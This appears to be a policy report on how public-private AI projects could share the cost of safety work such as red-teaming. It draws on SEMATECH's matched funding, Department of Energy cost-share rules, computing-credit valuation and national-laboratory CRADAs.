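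In 1992, Kamien, Muller and Zang extended this kind of model to firms that share all of their results. *Cooperation in R&D* (Bhattacharya, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2012) summarizes their findings. If the firms share everything and decide on spending together, prices are lower, and profits and total welfare are higher, than under any other arrangement in the model. If they share everything but each sets its own budget, they do the least research of all, because each can wait for the others to pay. The last row of the table shows the same pattern. With a spillover of 1, research is 8.6 when the firms decide alone and 24.0 when they decide together.

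A contract that requires partners to share their safety results could reduce the total amount of safety work if each company still sets its own safety budget. A contract that also requires a minimum contribution from each company would avoid that.

The threshold of one half applies to firms that sell identical products. In Kamien, Muller and Zang's model, cooperation without extra sharing starts to improve total welfare at a lower level of spillovers when the products are less alike. A national laboratory doesn't sell a product that competes with its partner's, so there is much less reason to worry that the two will agree to do too little. There is more reason to worry when two developers of competing models join the same project.

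### Does safety knowledge spill over?

These models apply to safety only by analogy. The research in them reduces the cost of making a product, while safety work reduces the chance of harm, often to people who never bought the product. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their analysis "very partial". Tsoy's model is a somewhat closer fit, because accidents in it add to a firm's costs, so safety work lowers costs as research does. But this is true only of harm that the firm pays for, and the cost share has to make up separately for harm that others bear.

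If the analogy is good enough to use, the partners need to know whether safety knowledge has high or low spillovers. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give reasons to think they are high. Everyone can use a public good without leaving less for others. A published method for testing models fits this description, since any developer can copy it. Companies may invest too little in safety because they expect to benefit from other companies' safety work.

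d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add another reason in a correction to their earlier paper. They argue that it is harder for a firm to keep the benefits of general, early-stage research to itself than those of applied development. Much safety research is general in this sense, such as work on how to score dangerous answers or detect deception. Reputation could also create spillovers, because an accident at one company might make customers and governments distrust the whole industry. Preventing that accident would help the company's rivals, although some of them might have gained customers from it.

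Much safety work is specific to one model. If engineers retrain a model to stop giving instructions for a dangerous synthesis, a rival's model can still give them. Guards at a computing center protect only the weights stored there.

Companies can also keep what they learn secret, and sometimes they should. A list of prompts that get a model to explain how to make a pathogen would help other red teams, but it would also help anyone who wanted to make one. Partners might share such a list only among themselves, which would make it what economists call a club good. Members can all use a club good without using it up, but outsiders can't use it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety advances make models more capable. A government that wants to limit the spread of those capabilities has a reason to keep the safety advances secret.

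Each argument seems right about a different part of the budget. Test design probably has high spillovers, while security, logging and incident response mostly have low ones. Red-teaming is in between, since a fault in one model may suggest where to look in another. In the illustrative $12 million project, test design cost $60,000, about 3% of the $2.03 million spent on safety during the project, and red-teaming cost $240,000. If those proportions are realistic, most safety spending has low spillovers between companies, even when the public benefits a great deal from it.

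That makes cooperation between rivals riskier than the public good argument suggests. In Tsoy's model, competing firms generally spend more on their own safety training than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because each firm wants an advantage over the others. If they set those budgets together, they would have a reason to cut them. The provider, by contrast, may do too little safety work, because that work helps every firm but the fees the provider can negotiate don't fully reward it.

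A joint project with several rival companies could therefore set one budget for shared test methods and require every member to contribute. The agreement should also set a minimum that each company must spend on safety work for its own models, but it should not let the companies agree on a maximum.

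## What equal matching did at SEMATECH

In August 1987, 14 American chip makers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, set up a research consortium called SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"). They were losing sales to Japanese companies that produced fewer defective chips, and they wanted to catch up. For about eight years the US Department of Defense roughly matched their contributions.

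Many chip companies never joined SEMATECH, so economists could compare members' overall research spending with that of non-members. They didn't study safety spending, but the consortium also had to decide how much to spend on making production safer, because chip plants use poisonous gases and solvents.

### What each side paid

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. A company with $50 million in chip sales therefore paid 2% of them, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members also lent SEMATECH more than half of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months at a time.

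Money from federal, state and local governments could not exceed half of the total, and it came very close. By the end of 1991, governments had contributed $402.2 million and members $406.8 million, on the accounting used in GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits federal spending for Congress.)

The true public share was slightly higher, because five of the 13 members that answered GAO's questions had included some of their SEMATECH costs in the overhead they charged on other federal contracts. The three that gave amounts reported about $3.7 million in all, a tiny sum compared with the members' total.

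Several rules discouraged companies from letting others pay first. Companies that joined late owed dues for the years they had missed, and members had to give two years' notice before leaving. Members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's knowledge for two years, after which other US companies could license it for a nominal royalty. Suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could sell it only to members for the first year.

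The equipment rule gave members an advantage but limited suppliers' sales. Japanese companies bought 42% of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), and a supplier that could not sell to them for a year lost a large part of its market. SEMATECH had concluded in 1989 that American suppliers might not survive without major help. In 1991 it dropped the rule because suppliers had to compete worldwide to succeed. Members could still order and receive new equipment first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months, but suppliers could sell to anyone once a product was ready. SEMATECH also ended the two-year period of exclusive licensing.

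The government had little say in the research it was paying for, because Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change SEMATECH's program. Before the department's research agency, DARPA, released money in May 1988, it did get SEMATECH to agree to write a detailed operating plan and spend at least 20% of its budget on outside research. By 1991 SEMATECH was spending about 48% outside, mostly through contracts with suppliers. The minimum probably made little difference by then, since the members had decided for their own reasons to help the suppliers.

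### What the match should do in theory

Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons why rivals might join SEMATECH. Under their "commitment" hypothesis, members promise one another to do research that also benefits competitors and that each would otherwise leave to others. Total research spending then rises, by at most the 1% of sales that members pay in dues. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members pool research that each would have done anyway, so spending falls. They argued that only the first hypothesis justifies a subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing research have a reason to share it without a subsidy.

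They used a formula to predict how much members would save by sharing. In slightly simplified notation, a company's "effective research" is

E = I + (1 + m)θS

Here *I* is what the company spends on its own research, *S* is the total of all members' dues, and *m* is the government's matching rate, which is 1 if the government adds a dollar for every dollar of dues. The last term, *θ*, measures how useful a dollar of SEMATECH's research is to one member, compared with a dollar of the member's own research.

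Suppose 14 companies of equal size each pay 1% of their sales. Their dues add up to 14% of one company's sales, and the match doubles that to 28%. Each member gains effective research worth 28θ% of its sales. But it was already doing as much research as it wanted, so it cuts its own research by the same amount. Its total research spending, including dues, falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. Without the match, it would fall by (14θ − 1)%.

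| Usefulness of a SEMATECH dollar (*θ*) | Change in a member's total research spending, with the match | Without the match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | −0.4% of sales | +0.3% of sales |
| 8.6 cents | −1.4% of sales | −0.2% of sales |
| 10 cents | −1.8% of sales | −0.4% of sales |

With the match, the dues are worth paying if each dollar SEMATECH spends is worth more than about 3.6 cents to each member, compared with 7.1 cents without it. A match can therefore attract companies that find the joint work only half as useful as they would otherwise need to.

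In this model, however, the match doesn't produce any extra knowledge. Effective research is the same with and without it, and the members keep the public money as savings. This complete crowding out happens because joint research is a perfect substitute for a company's own research in the formula.

### What happened to research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested the effect of membership using data on 71 US companies from 1970 to 1993. They had 689 firm-years (one firm-year is one company's figures for one year). The sample included only companies whose main business was chips, so it covered just 6 of the 14 members and left out IBM, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard.

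Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. New companies entering the industry could explain part of the difference, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's usual spending, its spending the year before and its age, as well as for industry-wide changes. They reported that membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points.

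They took a fall of 1.4 percentage points of sales as a rough middle value. The members in their data had $20.7 billion in sales in 1991, so those members spent about $300 million a year less than they would have without SEMATECH. In the formula, that fall corresponds to the middle row of the table, where a SEMATECH dollar is worth 8.6 cents to each member. If that is right, nearly all of the saving came from the match, although the calculation assumes that every member paid 1% of sales, and the largest paid less.

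The result fits the sharing hypothesis better than the commitment hypothesis, but the profit figures are a reason for caution. Members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 points relative to non-members, several times the estimated saving on research. Something else was probably helping them, such as the growing importance of microprocessors compared with memory chips. Fast-growing sales could also have lowered the ratio of research to sales without any company cutting its research. Irwin and Klenow checked whether Intel alone explained their findings and found that it didn't.

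The comparison also can't detect an effect that SEMATECH had on members and non-members alike. Irwin and Klenow surveyed all 14 past and current members, but only five replied. Three said joining had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

### Errors in the estimate

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) went back to the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that the columns for research relative to sales and research relative to assets were swapped, so the published range of 1.0 to 1.8 points describes research relative to assets.

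They found another error in the results for sales. An estimate that gave all companies equal weight was printed as a fall of 1.04 points but should have been a fall of about 0.01. When larger companies counted for more, the fall was 1.53 points. Applied to the same $20.7 billion in sales, the corrected equal-weight estimate implies that members cut about $2 million a year, and the other implies about $317 million. The $300 million estimate therefore depends on giving larger companies more weight. That may be reasonable if large members gained most from SEMATECH, but the estimate is much weaker evidence than a result that holds under both weightings.

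The comparison group was also poor. Twelve of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making chips, and only 11, including all six members, made a broad range of them. When Flamm and Wang looked only at broad producers, they estimated a fall of between 0.2 and 1.35 points, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no change. They then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates became less certain. They concluded that SEMATECH seems to have reduced members' research spending somewhat, and that this isn't evidence either way on whether the subsidy was justified.

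Flamm and Wang also disputed the claim that a fall in spending is evidence of sharing. Rivals that set research budgets together may cut them when spillovers are low, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two companies each need $30 million of preliminary research and $20 million of their own development to earn $45 million. Neither goes ahead alone, because it would lose $5 million. If they split the preliminary research, each pays $35 million and makes a profit, so their combined research spending rises from nothing to $70 million.

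### Why spending less can be harmless

Even if members did cut their research, they may not have learned any less. Suppose 14 companies each spend $1 million testing the same new machine. If SEMATECH tests it once and shares the results, the companies learn the same thing for $1 million instead of $14 million. According to GAO, at least 8 of the 13 members that replied had adopted SEMATECH's standard method for working out the full cost of owning a machine, and more than 100 suppliers had asked for the software.

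AI developers could share safety tests in the same way, but they would get the same safety for less money only under certain conditions. One condition is that the results apply to every developer that receives them. Chip makers could share a test because they were buying the same machine. Developers that build different models can share test questions and a scoring method, but each still has to run the test on its own model.

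The repeated work must also be real duplication, such as measuring a machine's running costs twice. A second search for an unknown fault may not be a waste of money. If two red teams each have a 60% chance of finding a certain fault, and their chances are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one finds it. Replacing them with a single shared team halves the cost but lowers that chance to 60%.

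Finally, someone has to want the total amount of safety work to stay high enough. A chip maker that learned too little about manufacturing would have sold worse chips, so it had a reason to keep its effective research at the level that suited it. An AI developer that bears only a small part of any harm may have been testing too little before it joined. If sharing makes tests cheaper, it could keep testing at that low level and spend less. Shared tests may still help a small developer that did no testing because it couldn't afford to design its own.

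### Whether members thought it was worth the money

Flamm and Wang report that a 1996 study by Link, Teece and Finan calculated members' private rate of return on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had finished by April 1993. The study relied on companies' own estimates of the benefits and counted a benefit as zero if a company wouldn't put a number on it, so Link and his coauthors thought the results were probably too low. But members had never tracked the benefits consistently, so the estimates they did give are hard to trust. The study also left out benefits to nonmembers, so it can't show whether taxpayers got good value.

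In 1992, six members told GAO that they were at least breaking even, and two said they had first done so in 1991. NCR, one of the six, said SEMATECH had brought new technology into its manufacturing 9 to 12 months sooner. Harris and LSI Logic had received less than they expected. Both had joined for help with manufacturing methods and were less interested in developing equipment with suppliers. They left the consortium, as did Micron Technology. Equal matching had reduced what each member paid, but it didn't ensure that members would agree on how to spend the money.

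GAO also asked what members would do if the government cut its contribution from $100 million to $80 million a year. Ten of the 12 remaining members were unwilling to make up the difference. Texas Instruments said it would have to take the money from areas such as developing new products. Motorola disagreed and expected members to find a solution.

Federal funding ended in fiscal 1996, and members then paid more than they had before, according to Flamm and Wang. Their earlier refusals were therefore poor evidence of what they would do without a subsidy. The comparison isn't perfect, because the industry had recovered by then and foreign companies were starting to join SEMATECH's projects. But if a government asks companies whether they would pay for safety work on their own while it is still offering to share the bill, it should expect them to understate what they can afford.

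In its September 1992 report, GAO drew eight lessons for future consortia. It recommended that industry lead and pay at least half, that the consortium study the whole industry before setting goals, and that small companies get some access to the results. It also warned that nobody had set criteria for ending federal support. None of the eight lessons concerned worker safety or pollution, though a public campaign over SEMATECH's toxic chemicals had already begun.

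### The campaign over toxic chemicals

The Campaign for Responsible Technology, an alliance of community, labor and environmental groups, wanted Congress to make the environment an explicit goal and budget item for SEMATECH. The consortium's federal funding was up for renewal in 1992, which gave the campaign some leverage. The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* reported that the campaign wanted research into replacements for dangerous gases such as phosphine and diborane, and for solvents linked to reproductive harm in workers.

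SEMATECH's spokesman was noncommittal and said it was already doing "a tremendous amount of work in this area". SEMATECH had demonstrated a way to clean and reuse acid, and had replaced some of the poisonous gas arsine with solid arsenic, which one of the campaigners called an important achievement. But the campaigners had also asked which dangerous substances SEMATECH used and how it planned to eliminate them, and they never received a list.

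It is hard to tell how much SEMATECH was spending on this work. GAO listed $287 million of outside research for 1988 to 1992 by subject, and none of the subjects was the environment or worker safety. The closest by name was "contamination-free manufacturing", at $12.8 million, but its purpose was to keep particles off the chips. SEMATECH didn't divide internal costs such as salaries by project, so its staff could have done safety work that wasn't recorded as such.

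The campaign reportedly got Congress to set aside $10 million of SEMATECH's federal money for environmental research. That would be a tenth of SEMATECH's typical annual federal grant, or about a twentieth of its whole budget. The set-aside remains unconfirmed. The main research authorizations in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1993* (1992) include $200 million for a separate military environmental research program, but no $10 million set-aside for SEMATECH. Congress could have put it elsewhere in the act, in a spending bill or in a committee's instructions.

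Chip companies also paid for safety research outside SEMATECH. Digital Equipment, IBM and the industry's trade association each financed a university study of miscarriages among women who worked in chip plants. All three studies found higher rates in some production jobs, and the suspected cause was a group of solvents called ethylene-based glycol ethers. By 1996 most chip makers had voluntarily stopped using them, according to NSF's *$10 Million Research Center Aims to Advance Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1996).

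That research center was a second case of equal matching, this one for environmental and safety work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research for the US government, and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which funds university research for the chip industry, each committed $1 million a year for five years. SEMATECH added $750,000 to help start it. The University of Arizona led the center, together with MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They planned to look for safer solvents and ways to use less water and energy.

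The $10 million for the center was separate from the reported set-aside of the same amount. The center's two main funders together gave $2 million a year, about 1% of the $200 million that SEMATECH had been spending each year on manufacturing research.

### Would members have paid without a set-aside?

Companies would probably have paid for some of the work anyway. SEMATECH had replaced some of its arsine gas and developed acid recycling before the 1992 campaign, and companies paid for the miscarriage studies themselves. Industry also agreed to pay half the cost of the Arizona center when SEMATECH's own subsidy was about to end.

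Companies had financial reasons to do much of this. Recycling acid reduces waste and can make the acid purer, and a solvent that harms workers can lead to lawsuits and make hiring harder. SEMATECH's international successor later opened an environment, safety and health center, and Silicon Semiconductor's *Sematech tackles green issues* described the center's aims as lower energy use, lower costs and greater productivity. Federal support for SEMATECH had ended years earlier, so members probably paid for at least part of the center.

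There is less evidence that members would have paid for work that mainly protected people outside their plants, such as neighbors whose groundwater was at risk. The campaigners thought this work needed its own budget line because, as one of them put it, the industry wasn't against preventing pollution but wasn't "structured to do it". AI red-teaming for pathogen risks is similar in that most of the benefit goes to strangers.

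Even if Congress did set aside $10 million, members could have counted work they had already planned as part of it, so the set-aside may have added much less than that. SEMATECH's published spending for the years before the campaign has no environmental line, so there is no baseline for calculating the difference. Partners in an AI project can avoid this problem by recording what each company already spends on each kind of safety work before they agree on a set-aside.

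## Choosing the cost share and the form of payment

SEMATECH's members paid about half of its costs. A company in the Genesis Mission can pay as little as a fifth of the cost of its own research. The company may pay nothing or the full cost for a given piece of safety work, depending on who does the work and how the contract classifies it.

### The Genesis rules

The Department of Energy's funding call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), requires a company doing basic or applied research to cover at least 20% of the allowable costs of its own part of the project. For demonstration and commercial application (testing a technology in realistic conditions or bringing it to market), the minimum is 50% of the total cost.

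In April the Department of Energy added that the 50% rule covers every type of entity and that it would grant no waivers. The March call had exempted national laboratories from cost sharing, so a team planning a demonstration with a laboratory should ask which rule applies. Universities and nonprofits generally owe no cost share for research, and partners that receive no federal money owe no share.

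The percentages apply to the total cost, not to the federal money. On a $100 research budget, a company pays at least $20 and the department pays up to $80, so the company adds at least a quarter of what it receives. If a team includes several companies, they can divide their combined share among themselves. A large company could therefore cover a startup's share, and the startup would pay nothing for its own red-teaming.

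Separately from the 20% cost share, the department expects in its call that a project's companies will together receive up to about 20% of the requested budget. If a team requests $15 million, its companies might get $3 million and owe $750,000 in cost share, which is less than 5% of the project's full cost of $15.75 million.

Who does the safety work matters as much as the cost-share percentage. The company owes a fifth of the cost of red-teaming if its own staff do it, but nothing if the laboratory does it as part of its own research budget. Inside Government Contracts counted 157 companies in the first 278 projects. Those that receive money must negotiate an agreement with the department, even if they work under another organization's award.

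### Where the percentages come from

The call bases its cost shares on section 988 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. That section requires non-federal sources to pay at least 20% of the cost of research and development and at least 50% of the cost of demonstration and commercial application. An earlier provision from the Energy Policy Act of 1992 already set the same minimums.

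Congress chose these percentages for energy technology, where a higher share for demonstration makes sense because a company near the market can expect to keep more of the benefit. In safety work, the company may keep less of the benefit as release approaches. Red-teaming just before release mainly protects people outside the company, yet the company's share of the cost could rise from 20% to 50% if the department treats that stage as demonstration. Neither percentage is based on how much of the harm the company would bear, which should determine its share of safety costs.

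The law is more flexible than the Genesis rules. It exempts basic research from the 20% minimum and lets the energy secretary reduce or remove that minimum for applied research. The secretary can also reduce the 50% share, taking technological risk into account. The department chose to charge companies for basic research and to rule out waivers for demonstration, so it could probably lower the company's share of safety work without a new law.

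Section 988 bars the department from requiring a company to repay the federal share as a condition of an award, so the department can't lend a company money for safety work and recover it from later sales. The section doesn't apply to CRADAs, and partners that use one can negotiate their contributions without its cost-share minimums.

### Fixed payments and reimbursement

Companies receive either fixed milestone payments or reimbursement of their costs, on terms that Inside Government Contracts (2026) compares to those of a federal grant. Neither form includes a profit fee.

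Under the milestone form of payment, the Department of Energy lists an estimated total cost, a federal payment and a company share for each milestone. The department has ten business days to accept or reject the result, and pays within 30 days of a valid request. Because the federal payment is fixed, the company pays for any extra testing. It can generally keep what it saves by testing less than planned, if it meets its cost share and the department accepts the model.

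Under reimbursement, the company can draw federal money as it spends, which helps a small company that can't wait months for payment. The company can also charge unplanned safety work to the project if the cost is allowable and the budget has room. If overhead costs less than expected, the company can spend the difference on direct costs such as red-teaming. But the federal contribution still has a ceiling.

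In both forms, the department doesn't have to pay for changes to the project, and a company that starts extra work before both sides agree in writing does so at its own risk. The department's technical representative may be the first official to notice that a model needs more testing, but can't order work that raises the project's cost, and the company doesn't have to follow the representative's advice to do such work. Only the agreements officer can commit the department to paying.

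If a red team finds a serious fault that the company expects to cause a significant delay or cost increase, the company must report it promptly and can then ask for a larger budget. The deadline stays the same in the meantime. Partners could save time by including an optional second round of red-teaming in the original agreement, with a price and a rule for when to use it. They should check the current wording first, because the Department of Energy posted revised sample agreements on July 20, 2026, and this report describes the July 2 version.

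### Who pays for another $500,000 of red-teaming

Suppose a company's part of a project costs $10 million. The company's share is 20%, so it pays $2 million and the department pays $8 million. (This is more than the Genesis call envisions for companies, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.) The partners then discover that the model needs another $500,000 of red-teaming. The table shows what each side pays.

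| How the partners handle the extra work | Company pays | Department pays | Company's share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement under a raised budget | $100,000 | $400,000 | 20.0% |
| Demonstration, funded at half | $250,000 | $250,000 | 21.4% |
| Capped award or fixed price | $500,000 | $0 | 23.8% |

The company's share of the total project cost barely changes, but its share of the cost of the extra work ranges from 20% to 100%. If the company would bear a fifth of any harm, paying $100,000 for the red-teaming is worthwhile once the work prevents $500,000 of expected harm. Under the capped award, the same work would have to prevent $2.5 million of expected harm to be worthwhile for the company.

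The company could also keep the total at $10 million by cutting $500,000 of research. Neither side would then pay more, but the red-teaming would be paid for entirely with money meant for research. Project managers with research they can spare may prefer this to reopening the contract. Managers with none to spare have a reason to decide that the model has been tested enough.

The difference between the first two rows depends on whether red-teaming is classified as research or demonstration. Attacking an unfinished model in a laboratory looks like research, while testing a hosted version with outside users could count as demonstration. The partners should agree on the classification before they sign, because each will have a financial interest in the answer once the bill arrives.

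### What computing credits are really worth

In the same $10 million example, suppose the company meets its $2 million share with computing credits. Customers would pay $2 million for that much computing, but it costs the company only $600,000 to supply. The company is credited with 20% of the project's funding, but it bears only $600,000 of the two sides' $8.6 million in actual costs, or about 7%. If the partners had valued the credits at cost, the company would still owe $1.4 million.

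The $600,000 figure applies only if the company has spare computers. If it has to turn away paying customers to supply the credits, it gives up close to $2 million, and the market price is a fair measure of its contribution.

The Genesis rules don't clearly settle which value to use. The Department of Energy generally applies both a company's usual accounting policies and the federal cost principles for contractors, which start from what a company spends. But it lets companies negotiate the accounting principles for their cost share. The cap at fair market value may not apply, since computing credits are arguably a service and not property. Even if the cap does apply, it would allow the full $2 million.

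Under the Department of Energy templates, the parties must agree on any special valuation terms by the time they complete the first milestone if they use the milestone form, or by the time they sign the agreement if they use the reimbursement form. Otherwise, the standard rules apply.

The value assigned to computing credits also affects which safety work the company prefers. If credits count at full price but cost the company 30 cents on the dollar, paying its 20% share in credits costs it 6 cents per dollar of safety work, compared with 20 cents in cash. That gives it a reason to prefer work that uses computing over work that needs staff. The project could then end up with millions of automated attacks and too few biologists to interpret the results.

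The templates allow the company's share to come from state governments and other third parties, so a startup could apparently meet its obligation with credits donated by a cloud provider. Applicants must document that they haven't counted the same contribution toward another federal award.

The partners can avoid much of this by recording both the market price of each contribution and what it costs the contributor to supply. They should count computing credits only when the project uses them, and value them at that day's price, because computing prices can fall during a three-year project. For safety work that depends on people, they can require a minimum contribution in cash or staff time.

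### Four ways to write safety into the agreement

The simplest choice is to apply the same cost-sharing ratio to all project costs. Nobody then has to classify an engineer's hours as research or safety work, and the company has nothing to gain by mislabeling them. But a single ratio doesn't protect safety work from cuts once the partners have fixed the total budget.

The company could also pay a lower share of the cost of safety work. The Genesis minimum applies to a company's total research costs, and the templates list a separate share for each milestone, so the partners could probably vary the rate within one project. In the $10 million example, the company could pay 5% of $1 million in safety work and about 21.7% of the other $9 million, and still pay $2 million in total. The lower rate would encourage extra testing only if the department also agreed to pay 95% of the cost of any additional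 safety work, up to a reasonably high limit.

The lower rate also gives the company a reason to stretch the definition of safety. Each $100,000 it reclassifies from research to safety saves it about $16,700. A specific list of eligible work would help, particularly if it excluded the accuracy tests that any developer would run.

The partners could also reserve a safety budget, like the set-aside reported at SEMATECH. Reserving 17% of the $10 million, the proportion in the illustrative project with a biological design model, would provide $1.7 million, of which the company would pay $340,000 at a 20% share. The sample agreements contain no such reserve, so the partners would have to add a rule that only the agreements officer can approve a transfer from it to research. The reserve should also include enough for retesting, because one that runs out early works like a capped award.

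With a paid safety milestone, the company receives a payment specifically for completing the safety work. The partners could turn the template's optional passage on adversarial attacks into a separate milestone due before release. If the red-teaming cost $500,000, the department would pay $400,000 after accepting the work and the company would cover the remaining $100,000.

Payment should depend on whether the red team carried out the agreed search, reported what it found and retested the fixes. If the company gets paid only when the team finds no serious faults, it has a reason to choose a team that won't find any. Ten business days is very little time to judge whether the team did the agreed work, so the department would need to find a qualified reviewer in advance.

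All four choices leave some room for gaming.

| Choice | How a company could game it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| One ratio for everything | Leave safety out of the first budget, then explain that no money remains | Safety hours fall below the plan while research hours don't |
| Lower share for safety | Relabel ordinary testing and debugging as safety work | Safety spending jumps after signing while spending on ordinary testing falls |
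| Reserved safety budget | Charge it for work the company had already planned, or use it up on easy tests | The company's own safety spending falls, or the reserve empties in a rush near the end |
| Paid safety milestone | Hire a weak red team, or give it a safer version of the model | An independent team quickly finds serious faults, or the released model differs from the tested one |

These signs aren't proof. Most safety spending may come near the end of a project because the model was late, and a good red team can miss a fault that another team finds in an hour. The partners can also see most of the signs only if they recorded the company's normal spending before the project began.

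Payment tied to a safety milestone suits work that the partners can specify in advance, such as running an agreed set of tests and retesting after repairs. A reserved budget with reimbursement is better for an open-ended search, where the amount of work depends on what the team finds. Nobody appears to have compared these payment terms in real AI projects, so this advice is based on the incentives they create.

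The department makes each award either at a fixed price or as reimbursement, so it is hard to combine a fixed price for the model with reimbursement for red-teaming. A team can instead assign the open-ended red-teaming to the national laboratory, which the department funds separately. The company would then have no direct financial reason to cut the red-teaming short, although it would still want to meet its deadline.

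### An equal match for open models

Under a 2025 award, the NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to help the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, build open AI models for science that anyone can use. Nvidia is providing about half of the funding for another organization's work, whereas a company in the Genesis Mission pays part of the cost of its own work.

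Nvidia's support includes its own computing systems and software, so the valuation problem arises here too. Nvidia hasn't published what its contribution costs to supply. If the whole $77 million were in kind and cost 30% of its stated value to supply, as in the earlier example, Nvidia would give up about $23 million, and its real share would be 24% instead of 51%. If Nvidia could have sold the same systems to other customers, its real share would be much closer to half.

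Neither funder's announcement gave a separate figure for safety testing, although the award documents may contain one. Without a separate budget, Ai2 has to pay for testing from the same money it uses to build the models. The NSF's and Nvidia's contributions don't depend on how much testing Ai2 does, and splitting the funding equally doesn't determine how much of the total goes to safety.

Outside researchers will probably do some of the testing at their own expense. Open models make this easier, because a university can examine the weights without asking permission, and it can look for the cause of a fault if the training data are public too. But volunteers test what interests them, and they usually start after the model is released.

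A reserve of one percent of the $152 million would provide $1.52 million for testing before then. That would cover 19 rounds of expert red-teaming at the $80,000 per round assumed earlier for five biologists working for two weeks. If the NSF and Nvidia split the reserve evenly, each would pay $760,000.

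## What agreements with national laboratories show

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay its partner. US laboratories have signed thousands of these agreements since the late 1980s, and economists have studied who paid for them and how companies' research changed. The main studies measured patents and research spending, not safety, so any lesson for AI safety is an inference.

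### How a CRADA works

The rules for these agreements are in section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a report for Congress, explain that the government may cover the laboratory's own costs, and that the work must fit the laboratory's mission without interfering with it.

Before the research starts, the laboratory can promise the company ownership of an invention or a license to use it. The government keeps a permanent free license for its own needs. The Department of Energy also keeps "march-in rights", which let it make the company license an invention to others in exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need. The parties can keep results confidential for up to five years, or up to 30 years for some nuclear information, according to the summary of the law in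 PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*.

The Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980 required every federal laboratory to help companies use its research. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 introduced cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), but only for government-run laboratories. The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 extended CRADA authority to contractor-run laboratories, which include most of the Department of Energy's. The Genesis Mission's Bridge Agreement uses this authority, as does an AI consortium at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

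### Who paid

By the end of August 1994, the Department of Energy's laboratories had signed more than 1,000 cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). *DOE Reaches 1,000 CRADA Goal* (1994) put the value of the first 1,000 at $1.9 billion, with industry paying about 56%. In 87 agreements with industry consortia, including five with SEMATECH, industry paid an average of 59%.

Those shares partly reflected the department's own policy. In most of its early agreements, it paid for the laboratory's side, up to half of the total cost, according to Mowery's *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators*, a paper for a National Science Foundation workshop. Industry's share was also mostly in kind. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002) found that before fiscal 1997, partners mainly covered the cost of their own scientists. A company could therefore be credited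 with half of a project while giving the laboratory little or no cash.

By fiscal 2001, partners' share had risen to 76%. They paid the full cost of 23% of active CRADAs and part of the laboratory's costs in another 15%. The department contributed $81 million that year, which implies that partners contributed about $257 million. That figure is rough because most laboratories estimated in-kind support from what partners had planned to give, and Lawrence Livermore, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, had no estimate.

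The share of funding that companies pay can rise even if no company pays more. Suppose a laboratory has two $1 million projects, and companies pay 50% of one and 90% of the other, for an average of 70%. If federal money runs out and the 50% project ends, the average rises to 90%.

### When the federal money stopped

Something like this happened in the late 1990s. Congress had provided money specifically for technology partnerships, most of it for the weapons laboratories. It then phased out that money and expected laboratory managers to pay for CRADAs from their ordinary research budgets. The table uses GAO's figures. The first column covers the weapons laboratories and production plants, and the others cover the 12 laboratories that worked most actively with companies.

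| Fiscal year | Dedicated federal money | New CRADAs | Active CRADAs | Agreements in which the outside party paid everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $49 million | 164 | 194 | 350 |
| 1995 | $214 million | 424 | 1,088 | 424 |
| 1998 | $56 million | 196 | 838 | 917 |
| 2001 | $0 | 166 | 606 | 1,527 |

The ordinary budgets mostly didn't replace the lost money. Active CRADAs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory fell from 256 to 79 in a single year, mainly for lack of funds. Managers at several laboratories told GAO that many projects ended early and others never got past negotiation because companies learned they would have to pay much or all of the laboratory's costs as well as their own. In fiscal 2002, the department's science office could fund only five of 12 multi-year projects that had passed peer review.

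The last column shows that the number of "work-for-others" agreements more than quadrupled between 1992 and 2001. Under these agreements, an outside party pays a laboratory the full cost of a specified job and usually owns any inventions. Many companies were still willing to pay the full cost of laboratory work when they controlled it and could keep the results. They have less reason to do so for red-teaming that mainly protects third parties.

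Companies do pay for safety technology that they can sell. The department's 1,000th CRADA was for a very thin battery for a card-sized detector that workers could wear to warn them of hazardous gas. SEMATECH also worked with federal laboratories on environmental and safety engineering for chip plants, although Schacht and McLoughlin don't report what either side spent.

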